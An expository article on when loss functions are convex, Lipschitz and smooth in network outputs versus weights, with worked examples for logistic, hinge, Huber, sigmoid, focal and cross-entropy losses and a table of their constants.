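# Convex and Lipschitz Loss Functions in Guarantees for Neural Network Training

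## The parts of a training guarantee

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step so that the function's outputs fit a set of examples, usually by lowering a single number called the training objective. A training guarantee is a theorem that, under listed assumptions, a certain number of steps brings the objective down to a certain level. Many such theorems assume that, whatever the correct label, the penalty for a wrong output is a convex (bowl-shaped) and L-Lipschitz function of the output. These properties are fairly easy to check but also easy to misapply, because a penalty that is convex as a function of the network's output may not be convex as a function of the weights.

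### From input to objective

An input x goes into a network with weights W, and the network gives the output z = f(x; W). A loss function ℓ compares z with the correct label y and returns a penalty ℓ(z, y). The average penalty over the n training examples is the training objective:

F(W) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁; W), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; W), yₙ)]

The examples stay fixed during training, so F depends on the weights alone. In a classifier with K classes, z is a list of K raw scores, called logits, one for each class. The softmax step turns them into probabilities. With two classes, a single number is enough.

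For example, a very small spam filter might take one non-negative number x, a score for suspicious wording, and output z = v · max(0, u·x), where u and v are its weights. A positive z means spam (y = +1) and a negative z means ordinary mail (y = −1). The logistic loss, a common choice for two classes, is ℓ(z, y) = log(1 + exp(−yz)). With u = 2 and v = 1, a spam message with x = 1.5 gets z = 3 and a loss of 0.049. An ordinary message with x = 0.5 is misclassified, with z = 1 and a loss of 1.313. If these two messages are the whole training set, the average loss is F = 0.681. Larger networks have the same structure, with a depth of D layers and a width of m units in each hidden layer.

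Notation varies between papers. *Learning with Gradient Descent and Weakly Convex Losses* (2021) writes the loss of a two-layer network as g(f(x, ω), y), where f is the network, ω is its weights, and g is convex in the prediction with a bounded slope. In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018), f is instead the loss, written f(z; y). It therefore helps to check which symbol stands for the output before using a theorem.

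### Convexity and subgradients

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line, or chord, between two of its points. For a loss with the label y held fixed, this means

ℓ(αz + (1−α)z′, y) ≤ α·ℓ(z, y) + (1−α)·ℓ(z′, y)

for all outputs z and z′ and every α between 0 and 1. Take the square function between 0 and 2: at the midpoint its value is 1, and the chord has height 2.

There is an equivalent description in terms of lines that touch the graph from below. A vector g is a subgradient of ℓ(·, y) at z if

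ℓ(z′, y) ≥ ℓ(z, y) + ⟨g, z′ − z⟩ for every z′,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product (multiply entry by entry, then add). Where a convex function has a gradient, the gradient is its only subgradient. At a kink there are many. For |z| at z = 0, every number between −1 and 1 qualifies: with g = 0.5 the line has height 1 at z′ = 2, and the function has height 2. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, give the equivalence: a function on an open convex set is convex exactly when it has a subgradient at every point.

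Convergence proofs use this inequality because it means that the slope at one point limits how low the function can go anywhere else. For the same reason, every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one.

### Lipschitz constants, norms and smoothness

Convexity puts no limit on steepness. A function is L-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most L times the distance moved:

|ℓ(z, y) − ℓ(z′, y)| ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖

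The logistic loss with y = −1 is 1-Lipschitz. Between z = 0 and z = 3, for example, it rises from 0.693 to 3.049, a change of 2.356, which is less than the distance of 3. The square function is not Lipschitz on the whole line because its slope grows without bound. Between 10 and 11, for example, it rises by 21. It is Lipschitz on any bounded interval, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that it is ρ-Lipschitz for inputs with absolute value at most ρ/2.

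The bars ‖·‖ stand for a norm, which measures the length of a vector. For the vector (3, −4), the Euclidean or L2 norm is 5, the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) is 7, and the L∞ norm (the largest absolute value) is 4. The constant L depends on which norm measures distance. Slopes are then measured in the dual norm ‖g‖*, the largest value of ⟨g, d⟩ over all vectors d with ‖d‖ ≤ 1. The L2 norm is its own dual, while L1 and L∞ are dual to each other. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, proves that a convex function is L-Lipschitz in a norm if and only if every subgradient has dual norm at most L.

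The function 3z₁ − 4z₂ has gradient (3, −4) everywhere. It is 5-Lipschitz in the L2 norm, 7-Lipschitz in the L∞ norm, and 4-Lipschitz in the L1 norm. For example, moving z by (1, −1), a distance of 1 in the L∞ norm, changes the value by 7. A value of L is therefore incomplete without a norm, and two papers that give different values for the same loss may both be right.

Some theorems assume smoothness in addition to the Lipschitz condition or in place of it. A function is β-smooth if it has a gradient everywhere and the gradient is itself β-Lipschitz, with its change measured in the dual norm. For example, log(1 + exp(z)) is ¼-smooth, so its slope can change by at most 0.25 between z = 0 and z = 1, where the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.731. The absolute value is Lipschitz but not smooth, since its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, while the square is smooth but not Lipschitz. Neither property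 implies convexity, and −z², for instance, is 2-smooth but concave.

### Gradient descent and the form of a guarantee

Gradient descent repeats one update:

W_{t+1} = W_t − η · ∇F(W_t)

Here ∇F is the gradient of the training objective with respect to the weights and η > 0 is the step size. With a large training set the full gradient is expensive, so in practice programs use stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

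W_{t+1} = W_t − η · g_t, where the average of the random vector g_t, given W_t, is ∇F(W_t)

Usually, g_t is the gradient of the loss on one randomly chosen example or on a small batch. If the objective is convex but has kinks, any subgradient can replace the gradient.

Suppose SGD picks the ordinary message in the spam filter above, with η = 0.5. The loss has slope 0.731 in z, so by the chain rule its gradient in (u, v) is (0.366, 0.731), and the weights move from (2, 1) to about (1.82, 0.63). The loss on that message falls from 1.313 to 1.022, the loss on the spam message rises from 0.049 to 0.163, and F drops from 0.681 to 0.593. A single SGD step can lower the loss on one example while raising it on another, which is why guarantees for SGD usually concern an average over the random choices.

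A typical guarantee then has this form. Choose any comparison weights U and any tolerance ε > 0. After T steps, the training method has produced weights Ŵ with

F(Ŵ) ≤ F(U) + ε.

The theorem gives T in terms of ε, the distance R from the starting weights to U, and the Lipschitz constant G of the objective as a function of the weights. For instance, if F is convex, T = R²G²/ε² steps of a suitable size are enough, which comes to 10,000 steps for R = 10, G = 1 and ε = 0.1. Theorems differ in which weights they use as Ŵ, so this is worth checking. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the average iterate, which is the mean of all the weight vectors visited, and mention as alternatives the best iterate and the last one, which practitioners mostly keep.

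L bounds the change in loss per unit change in the output, and G bounds the change in loss per unit change in the weights. For a linear model, z = ⟨w, x⟩, an L-Lipschitz loss gives G of at most L times the length of the longest input, so if L = 1 and the longest input has length 10, G is at most 10. Orabona advises against the common habit of setting such constants to 1, because keeping them makes it possible to check units. In the formula for T the units cancel, as they should in a count of steps.

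One reason to compare with U rather than with the best possible weights is that the best weights may not exist. With y = +1, the logistic loss approaches zero as z grows but never reaches it. In *A qualitative difference between gradient flows of convex functions*, Siegel and Wojtowytsch (2023) show the same problem for cross-entropy, the version of this loss for many classes. If a linear model classifies every example correctly, scaling up its weights keeps lowering the objective. They also prove that gradient flow on a convex function without a minimiser can approach the lowest value arbitrarily slowly. A fixed U avoids this problem, but a U with lower loss may lie farther from the starting weights. In a linear model with the single example x = 1, y = +1, starting from w = 0, the comparison weight 5 has loss 0.0067 at distance R = 5, and the weight 10 has loss 0.00005 at distance R = 10.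 Taking the starting weights themselves as U gives R = 0, but then the guarantee has almost no content. The strength of a guarantee therefore depends on the best U within reach, and someone has to prove that a U with low loss lies near the starting weights.

The guarantee also concerns the value of F, not the position of the weights. The lecture notes *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) explain why for general convex functions, which need not have a unique minimum for the weights to converge to.

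### Convex in the outputs, convex in the weights

"The loss is convex" can mean that ℓ(z, y) is convex in the output z, or that the penalty on each example, and therefore F(W), is convex in the weights W. The bound on T above needs convexity in the weights, but most neural network papers assume convexity in the output.

Part of the confusion comes from notation. The textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David writes the loss as ℓ(w, z), where w is the weight vector and z is a training example, meaning an input with its label. There, "ℓ(·, z) is convex" means that the loss is convex in the weights. In a paper that writes the loss as ℓ(z, y), where z is the network's output and y is the label, the nearly identical statement "ℓ(·, y) is convex" means that the loss is convex in the output.

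For a linear model, a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the weights. The textbook proves that a convex function of ⟨w, x⟩ + b is convex in w, and averaging over examples preserves convexity, so a linear classifier with logistic loss has a convex training objective. This fails once the model has a hidden unit. For the spam filter and a single ordinary message with x = 1, the output is 0 and the loss is 0.693 at both (u, v) = (4, 0) and (0, 4). At the midpoint, (2, 2), the output is 4 and the loss is 4.018, whereas convexity would require a loss of at most 0.693. The logistic loss is still convex in the output, but the output depends on the product of u and v, so the loss is not convex in the weights.

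Siegel and Wojtowytsch state that if a model depends non-linearly on its weights, the objective is generally not convex, even when the loss is convex in its first argument. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part I* (2021) gives a sharper result for regression. If the objective is convex for every choice of training labels, then the model's output at each training input must be linear in the weights. The paper calls this result fairly weak because the proof uses weights far from the minimum. It also shows that for models far enough from low-dimensional, the objective can fail to be convex even arbitrarily close to a minimiser.

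A function with a subgradient at every point is convex, so a non-convex objective must lack one somewhere. Software that differentiates a network returns ordinary gradients, with some convention at the kinks. The update formula still runs, but the inequality behind the convex proof may be false at the points it visits. Some theorems also do without convexity in the output. The 2018 over-parameterization paper extends its results to losses that are smooth in z and possibly non-convex. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the task of optimization theory as explaining when and why non-convex training reaches useful solutions. How far real objectives are from convex is an empirical question, and *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) calls the degree of non-convexity in practice "a bit of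 a mystery".

### How convex, Lipschitz and bounded came together

Convexity alone does not make a problem learnable, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show with a one-weight model. The prediction is w·x, the loss is the squared error, and w can be any real number. Suppose nearly all the data are copies of one example with a tiny input μ and the label −1. The weight w = −1/μ fits this example perfectly. The data may also include a rare example, with probability μ, whose input is 1 and whose label is 0. They choose μ so small that, with 99% probability, a training set of the given size contains only the common example. For 100 training examples, μ is about 0.00005.

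The learner must choose a weight without knowing whether the rare example exists. If it picks a weight below −1/(2μ), roughly −10,000, and the rare example exists, the expected loss is at least about 5,000, whereas w = 0 would have had a loss below 1. If it picks a higher weight and the rare example does not exist, its loss is at least ¼, where zero was possible. No deterministic rule avoids both errors, and randomised rules fail too. Limiting the weight to the range from −1 to 1 does not help by itself, because a rare example with an enormous input makes the squared loss too steep and causes the same trouble. Bounding both the weights and the steepness (or, for non-negative losses, the smoothness) is sufficient.

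The textbook therefore defines a convex-Lipschitz-bounded problem as one where the allowed weights form a convex set of vectors of length at most B, and the loss on every example is convex and Lipschitz in the weights. It credits the first study of this family to Zinkevich (2003) for online learning, where examples arrive one at a time, and to Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Sridharan and Srebro (2009) for learning from random samples. Orabona traces the ingredients further back, to Rockafellar's subgradients (1963), Shor's subgradient descent (1964) and a framework that Gordon introduced in 1999 and Zinkevich later named online convex optimization. The 2014 textbook made the three conditions a standard combination, and by 2019 it was a common test case. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019) uses convex 1-Lipschitz losses on a ball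 of radius 1 as its example. It treats as well known that SGD, with a step that pulls the weights back into the ball, comes within about 1/√n of the best expected loss on new data.

An exercise in the textbook describes a convex-Lipschitz-bounded problem with one weight that no computer program can learn, because evaluating the loss means deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts. Gradient descent needs slopes that can be computed, which is no obstacle for neural networks. The bound on the weights is a more practical problem, since few real applications have one. Orabona calls bounded domains a "crutch" and recommends comparing with an arbitrary fixed vector, so that the distance R to that vector replaces the bound B.

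## Checking a loss for a single label

The per-label assumption requires ℓ(·, y) to be convex and L-Lipschitz for every label y, with the same L for all labels. When the network has a single output z, single-variable calculus is enough to check this. Most errors come from treating the loss as a function of the wrong variable, or from assuming that a loss has the same properties as a similar, familiar one.

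### The procedure

With the label fixed, the loss is a function of the raw output z alone. Any function applied to z before the penalty, such as a sigmoid, is part of the loss and has to appear in the formula.

The next property to check is convexity. A loss with a second derivative is convex exactly when that derivative is never negative. A loss with kinks is convex if it is continuous, made of smooth pieces, and has a slope that never falls as z increases. These calculations are often unnecessary, because adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, as does taking the larger of two convex functions at each point or replacing z by az + b in a convex function.

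Another quick check is whether the loss is bounded above, since a nonconstant function that is bounded above on the whole real line cannot be convex. If a convex function has a nonzero slope at some point, its tangent line there increases without bound in one direction, and the function never drops below that line.

The next step is to find the steepest slope of the loss. The smallest valid L is the largest absolute slope, or the value the absolute slopes approach if they never reach it. The smoothness constant β is the largest absolute second derivative, provided the slope has no jumps. With one output, the L1, L2 and L∞ norms all equal the absolute value, so there is no need to specify a norm for L.

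The last step is to repeat the check for the other labels. If a regression loss depends only on z − y, changing the label shifts the graph sideways and leaves the constants unchanged. Many two-class losses depend only on yz, which is positive when the output has the right sign. For these, switching the label mirrors the graph, which also leaves the constants unchanged. Class weights can make the constants differ between labels. If a spam filter multiplies the logistic loss on ordinary mail by five, then L = 1 for spam and L = 5 for ordinary mail, and a theorem that requires a single constant must use 5.

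If a loss is not convex for one label, averaging it over a training set may not make it convex. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009), a paper on estimating two-class probabilities, proves that a loss is convex for both labels exactly when its average over every finite training set is convex in the predictions. Convexity for both labels is enough because a sum of convex functions is convex. It is also necessary because the average over a single example is the loss for that example's label.

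### Hinge, logistic, absolute and Huber loss

The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − yz). It is convex by the maximum rule because both pieces are straight lines. Its slope is 0 where yz > 1 and −y where yz < 1, so its Lipschitz constant is L = 1. The slope jumps at yz = 1, so the loss has no smoothness constant.

For the logistic loss with y = +1, let p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) be the sigmoid of the output, the predicted probability of the correct label. The slope is −(1 − p), which lies between −1 and 0, and the second derivative is p(1 − p), which lies between 0 and ¼. The loss is therefore convex with L = 1 and β = ¼. Papers that use labels 0 and 1 call the same function binary cross-entropy. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) derives the same ¼ but uses 1 in its theorem, which requires a constant of at least 1.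 Any larger constant is also valid, so a paper that uses one does not necessarily contradict these values.

The absolute loss |z − y| is convex with L = 1. Like the hinge loss, it has a kink and no smoothness constant.

The Huber loss equals ½(z − y)² when |z − y| is at most a threshold τ, and τ|z − y| − ½τ² otherwise. Its slope in z is the residual z − y, clipped to [−τ, τ]. The slope never decreases as z grows, so the loss is convex, with Lipschitz constant L = τ and smoothness constant β = 1. With τ = 1, a residual of 10 gives a loss of 9.5, while half the squared error gives 50.

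### Squared error needs a bounded range

Half the squared error, ½(z − y)², has second derivative 1 everywhere, so it is convex with β = 1. It has no global Lipschitz constant because its slope, z − y, is unbounded.

A constant does exist once the residuals are bounded. For any two outputs z and z′,

½(z − y)² − ½(z′ − y)² = ½(z − z′) · [(z − y) + (z′ − y)].

If |z − y| and |z′ − y| are both at most B, the bracket is at most 2B in absolute value, and the loss changes by at most B·|z − z′|. So the loss is Lipschitz on this range with constant L = B.

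Papers use B for different quantities. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) gives L = 2B for the same loss because its B bounds the output and the label separately. If both lie between −10 and 10, the residual can reach 20 and L is 20, whereas a range of 0 to 10 for both limits the residual to 10 and makes L 10. Leaving out the factor ½, as Mu and Klabjan do, doubles each of these constants and raises β to 2.

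Justifying the bound B is harder. Toure and Stephens argue that network outputs are often bounded in practice, citing tanh or sigmoid output functions, the need for finite numbers, and gradient clipping, which caps the length of each gradient. These are weak grounds for a proof. A sigmoid does bound the output, but it destroys convexity, as shown below. Finite single-precision numbers go up to about 10³⁸, which is too large to be a useful value for B. Clipping limits only each step, so the range of possible outputs still grows with the number of steps. A proof needs bounded inputs and an argument that the weights stay in a known region.

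Clipping the output at ±B before squaring the error bounds the loss, so the loss cannot be convex. The Huber loss stays convex because it grows linearly for large errors instead of levelling off. For unbounded regression, Toure and Stephens recommend the Huber loss or the absolute loss.

### What exponential and sigmoid loss cost

The exponential loss exp(−yz) is convex because its second derivative, also exp(−yz), is positive. Its slope has the same size, and since exp(−yz) is unbounded, the loss is neither Lipschitz nor smooth. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + exp(yz)) is Lipschitz and smooth but not convex. It equals 1 − p, where p is again the probability of the correct label. Its slope has size p(1 − p), which is at most ¼, and its second derivative is at most 1/(6√3) ≈ 0.096 in size. It cannot be convex because it stays between 0 and 1 without being constant. For example, it is 1.000 at yz =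 −10 and 0.5 at yz = 0, but at the midpoint yz = −5 it is 0.993, above the chord's 0.75.

A linear model with a single weight w shows how each failure affects training. The model trains on one example with x = 1 and y = +1, starting at w = −10 with step size 0.1. The initial prediction, −10, is badly wrong.

- With logistic loss the slope is close to −1, and w reaches 0 after about 110 steps.
- With exponential loss the slope is −22,026, and a single step throws w to about 2,193. If the next example has the label −1, its loss is exp(2193), a number that overflows double precision.
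- With sigmoid loss the slope is −0.000045, and w needs about 220,000 steps to reach 0.

Restricting the outputs to |z| ≤ B gives the exponential loss a Lipschitz constant of L = exp(B), which grows too quickly with B to be useful. The step count R²G²/ε² grows with the square of L, so for B = 10 the guarantee requires about 485 million times as many steps as with logistic loss.

The flat region of the sigmoid loss is not always a drawback. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studies it in supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further on example answers. The paper compares two losses, −log p and 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a piece of text). With respect to the correct token's score, the first loss has a slope of size 1 − p and the second has a slope of size p(1 − p), so the second loss nearly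 ignores tokens that the model finds very unlikely.

Ignoring unlikely tokens helped on mathematics, which the models already knew well. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 22.7% after training on −log p and 36.5% after training on 1 − p. Keeping −log p but dropping every token with p below 0.2 gave 38.2%, although this objective is not continuous, because it jumps from 0 to 1.61 at p = 0.2. The two losses performed about equally on medical questions. On puzzles made of letters drawn with text characters, where the base models gave the correct tokens an average probability of about 0.01, −log p was clearly better. Li and colleagues' explanation is that unlikely tokens are often noise when the model is already strong, but are most of what there is to learn when it is weak. A convex loss protects against getting stuck far from the answer, which matters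 less when training starts close to it.

### Checking in the wrong variable

The loss −log p is Lipschitz in the logit z, which is the network's output. By the chain rule, its slope in z is −1/p times p(1 − p), or −(1 − p), which always lies between −1 and 0 and is −0.999 at p = 0.001. Checking in p would wrongly reject the loss, because its slope in p is −1/p, which is −1,000 at p = 0.001 and grows without bound in magnitude as p approaches 0.

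The same mistake can also make a loss that fails the check appear to pass. As a function of p, 1 − p is a straight line, so it is convex with L = 1. As a function of the logit z, it is the sigmoid loss, which is not convex. Li and colleagues work with the family (1 − p^α)/α, which approaches −log p as α goes to 0 and equals 1 − p at α = 1. They call these losses convex for α between 0 and 1, meaning convex in p. As a function of z, every loss in the family with α > 0 is concave wherever p is below α/(1 + α), so for α = ½ convexity fails below p = ⅓.

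Squared error after a sigmoid is a common loss that is convex in the predicted probability p but not in the logit z. With a correct label of 1, the loss is ½(1 − p)². Its second derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p)²(3p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below ⅓. For example, the loss is 0.500 at z = −10 and 0.125 at z = 0. The chord between these points has height 0.312 at z = −5, but the loss there is 0.493. The loss is also nearly flat where the model is most wrong. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved that squared error with a sigmoid can have exponentially many local minima even for a single neuron, although they left open whether natural data can produce so many.

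*Composite Binary Losses* gives an exact test for such combinations. It covers strictly proper losses, meaning losses whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probability equals the true one. Every such loss has a weight function w: its slope in the predicted probability q of the label +1 is −w(q)(1 − q) when y = +1 and w(q)·q when y = −1. The link ψ turns the probability into the output, z = ψ(q). For an increasing link, the loss is convex in z for both labels exactly when

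−1/q ≤ w′(q)/w(q) − ψ″(q)/ψ′(q) ≤ 1/(1 − q) for every q between 0 and 1.

Half the squared error has w = 1, so the term w′/w is zero. If the output is the probability itself, ψ″ is also zero and the loss passes the test. If a sigmoid produces the probability, then ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the middle expression becomes (1 − 2q)/(q(1 − q)), and the inequalities hold only for q between ⅓ and ⅔. This agrees with the direct calculation, in which convexity fails for q below ⅓ when y = +1 and, by symmetry, for q above ⅔ when y = −1.

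For −log p the weight is 1/(q(1 − q)), which equals ψ′ for the sigmoid, so the two terms cancel and the middle expression is zero everywhere. The same happens for any proper loss used with its canonical link, the one satisfying ψ′ = w, so the resulting loss is always convex.

Auer and colleagues describe the same pairing from the network's side, as a matching loss. If an increasing function φ turns the raw output z into a prediction, the matching loss is the one whose slope in z is φ(z) − t, where t is the target. Its second derivative is φ′(z), which is never negative, so the loss is convex in z. The sigmoid gives the logistic loss, and the identity gives half the squared error. The slope may still be unbounded, as it is for the squared error.

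### Variants of a convex loss

Focal loss multiplies −log p by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class, so examples the model already gets right count for less. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 keeps a hundredth of its original loss. *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (2026) proves that focal loss is strictly convex in p for every γ ≥ 0, but this does not imply convexity in the logit. *Are All Losses Created Equal* (2022) proves convexity in the logits only where p is at least 0.21.

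That threshold is sufficient but not sharp. With one output and γ = 2, the second derivative of focal loss changes sign at p ≈ 0.058, or a margin yz of about −2.8, and the loss is concave at margins below that. For example, the loss is 9.999 at yz = −10 and 3.875 at yz = −4, so convexity would require it to be at most 6.937 at the midpoint, yz = −7, but it is 6.988. The violation is small, and focal loss, unlike the sigmoid loss, keeps a slope of magnitude about 1 at large negative margins. However, a proof that uses convexity at every output does not cover focal loss.

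Label smoothing keeps the loss convex. It replaces the target 1 with, for example, 0.9, which makes the loss 0.9 times the logistic loss for the correct label plus 0.1 times the loss for the wrong one. This is convex by the sum rule, and its slope p − 0.9 lies between −0.9 and 0.1, so L = 0.9. In the image-classification experiments of *Are All Losses Created Equal*, focal loss, label smoothing, cross-entropy and squared error reached very similar test accuracy. Failing the convexity check therefore removes a guarantee but does not necessarily mean worse results.

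The table collects the constants for one output. In the last two rows, p is the predicted probability of the correct label.

| Loss | Formula | Convex in z? | Lipschitz constant L | Smoothness constant β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − yz) | yes | 1 | none |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−yz)) | yes | 1 | ¼ |
| Absolute | abs(z − y) | yes | 1 | none |
| Huber | ½(z − y)² up to distance τ, then straight lines | yes | τ | 1 |
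| Half squared error | ½(z − y)² | yes | none; B if abs(z − y) ≤ B | 1 |
| Exponential | exp(−yz) | yes | none; exp(B) if abs(z) ≤ B | none; exp(B) if abs(z) ≤ B |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(yz)) | no | ¼ | 0.096 |
| Half squared error after a sigmoid | ½(1 − p)² | no | 4/27 ≈ 0.148 | 0.077 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | −(1 − p)² log p | no | 1.13 | 0.50 |

### Lipschitz is not smooth

A loss can have a finite L but no finite β, or the reverse (see the table), so it can suit one theorem and not another. Toure and Stephens bound how much the loss changes when a lower-rank matrix replaces a weight matrix. Their bound is proportional to L, so it covers hinge loss, but it covers squared error only on a bounded range. Mu and Klabjan prove that gradient descent on a network with smooth activation functions reaches points where the gradient is arbitrarily small. They assume the loss is non-negative and smooth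 in the output, so their result covers squared error on the whole line but not hinge loss.

Smoothness can partly replace a Lipschitz constant when the loss is never negative. If ℓ is β-smooth in z, then at every output

(slope of ℓ)² ≤ 2β · ℓ(z, y).

If a β-smooth loss is never negative, its squared slope is at most 2β times its value, because a downhill step of length |slope|/β lowers the loss by at least slope²/(2β) and the loss cannot go below zero. Half the squared error, for which β = 1, meets this bound exactly. For example, a residual of 10 gives a slope of 10 and a loss of 50. A proof that bounds such a loss therefore also bounds its gradients. Mu and Klabjan use this inequality to bound the gradient in the weights without assuming that the loss is Lipschitz.

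## Extending the check to many classes

With K classes, the network's output z is a list of K logits. The loss then has a gradient with K entries instead of a single slope, and its Lipschitz constant depends on the choice of norm. As with one output, we fix the label and treat the loss as a function of z alone.

### One condition for every label

Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, state the per-label assumption in a typical form. For every label y, the function ℓ(·, y) must be non-negative, convex, 1-Lipschitz and 1-smooth, with ℓ(0, y) between 0 and 1. They measure distances in the Euclidean norm and write L for the loss, not its Lipschitz constant. They note in a footnote that their two-layer result needs neither non-negativity nor smoothness.

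In ℓ(·, y), the label y is fixed and only the logits vary. A classifier with K classes therefore has K functions to check, one per label, and each takes all K logits as input. *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification* (2017) writes the loss as Ψ_y, a separate function for each class y.

The assumption does not restrict how the loss changes with the label y. Training changes the weights and hence the outputs, but each example keeps its label, so a convergence proof uses the same label when it compares the loss at the current output with the loss at the output of the comparison weights U. Convexity in y would often make no sense, since classes such as "cat" and "dog" have no class halfway between them.

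*Principled Deep Neural Network Training through Linear Programming* (2018) is an exception. Its linear programs have to work for any data set of a given size, so it needs a Lipschitz constant for joint changes in output and label, which it calls "not a usual consideration in the literature". For the absolute loss summed over m outputs, this constant is 2m in the L∞ norm, compared with m when only the outputs change.

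If the loss is Lipschitz for each of K labels, the largest of the K constants works as a single L for all of them. In regression, there may be no single constant. For example, if the output stays between −1 and 1, half the squared error is Lipschitz with constant 1 + |y| for each label y, but no single constant works when labels can be arbitrarily large. Training with SGD requires a single constant to bound the size of a step, because SGD may draw an example with any label at any step.

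### Gradient and curvature of cross-entropy

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)). Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

ℓ(z, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The derivative of the last term with respect to z_k is p_k. The gradient is therefore

∇ℓ(z, y) = p − e_y,

where e_y is the vector with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. Each wrong class contributes its probability p_k, and the correct class contributes −(1 − p_y).

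For the logits (2, 1, 0), the probabilities are about (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). If the third class is correct, the loss is −log 0.090 ≈ 2.41 and the gradient is about (0.665, 0.245, −0.910), with Euclidean length 1.15. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41 and the gradient length is 0.42.

The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, comes from differentiating p. Raising z_k changes p_k at the rate p_k(1 − p_k) and every other p_j at the rate −p_j·p_k, so

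H = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The label has dropped out, because it enters the loss only through the linear term −z_y, which has no curvature. One calculation therefore settles convexity for all K labels.

A function with a Hessian is convex if its curvature dᵀHd is non-negative in every direction d. Here

dᵀHd = Σ p_k d_k² − (Σ p_k d_k)².

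This is the variance of a random number that takes the value d_k with probability p_k. A variance is never negative, so cross-entropy is convex in the logits. In the example, the direction d = (1, 0, −1) has mean 0.575 and mean square 0.755, so the curvature is 0.755 − 0.575² = 0.424.

The variance is zero only when all entries of d are equal, because softmax gives every class a positive probability. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. H therefore has rank K − 1, and its null space consists of the multiples of the all-ones vector (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026, *Is Softmax Loss all you need?*). Cross-entropy is convex but not strictly convex in z, so a theorem that assumes strict or strong convexity in the output does not cover it.

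### Lipschitz constants in three norms

The Lipschitz constant of a convex function in a given norm is the largest dual norm of its gradient. For p − e_y, three sizes matter:

- The absolute entries sum to 2(1 − p_y), so L = 2 in the L∞ norm.
- The largest absolute entry is 1 − p_y, so L = 1 in the L1 norm.
- The Euclidean length is at most √2·(1 − p_y), because the squares of the wrong-class probabilities add up to at most (1 − p_y)². So L = √2 in the L2 norm.

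*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) covers all these cases with one formula, which amounts to L = 2^(1−1/r) in the ℓr norm.

The ratio of the change in loss to the distance the logits move can approach these constants when the network puts nearly all its probability on one wrong class. Suppose the third class is correct and the logits move from (10, 0, 0) to (11, 0, −1). The loss rises from 10.000 to 12.000. The distance moved is 1 in the L∞ norm, 1.414 in the L2 norm and 2 in the L1 norm, so the ratios are 2.000, 1.414 and 1.000.

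Papers do not always use the smallest Lipschitz constant. *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification* gives 2 for both the L∞ and the L2 norm. The L2 constant is valid but √2 times larger than necessary, which would double the step count R²G²/ε². Toure and Stephens get √2 because p and e_y are both probability vectors, and two such vectors are never more than √2 apart in the L2 norm.

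With two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss applied to the difference between the logits. If the first class is correct, it equals log(1 + exp(−u)), where u = z₁ − z₂. This is 1-Lipschitz in u, but moving the pair (z₁, z₂) by a distance of 1 can change u by √2. A theorem for a single output therefore uses L = 1, and a theorem for two logits uses L = √2.

The choice of norm depends on what the rest of the proof bounds. Suppose a proof shows that no logit of a language model with 50,000 possible tokens moves by more than δ. The L∞ constant then bounds the change in loss by 2δ. Converting to the L2 norm first gives a distance of up to √50,000·δ and a bound of about 316δ, which is 158 times larger. Switching from L∞ to L2 can loosen a bound by a factor of √K, and *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification* develops a separate analysis to avoid this factor.

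The choice of distance carries over to the weights. In a linear classifier z = Wx, each logit is the inner product of one row of W with the input. If the input has length at most 1, a logit changes by at most the length of the change in its row. *The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) uses this to prove that cross-entropy is 2-Lipschitz in W when the distance between two weight matrices is the length of the longest row of their difference. The paper applies this result to classification with feature vectors of length 1 from CLIP, a model that links images and text.

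If the distance is instead the Euclidean length of all the weights together, the constant is √2 times the length of the input. Multiplying the constants of the loss and the model can give a larger constant than necessary, because the two may be steepest at different points. *Clipping the Price of Adaptivity at the Tail* (2026) shows that the product is exact for a linear model with cross-entropy, because the length of the gradient in W equals the length of p − e_y times the length of x at every point. With the logits (2, 1, 0) and an input of length 10, the gradient has length 11.5, and the upper limit over all logits is 14.1.

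### The smoothness constant

In the L2 norm, β is the largest value of the variance dᵀHd over directions d of length 1. The variance of a number confined to an interval of width w is at most w²/4. Two entries of a vector of length 1 differ by at most √2, so the variance is at most ½. It can reach ½ when two classes have probability ½ each, so β = ½.

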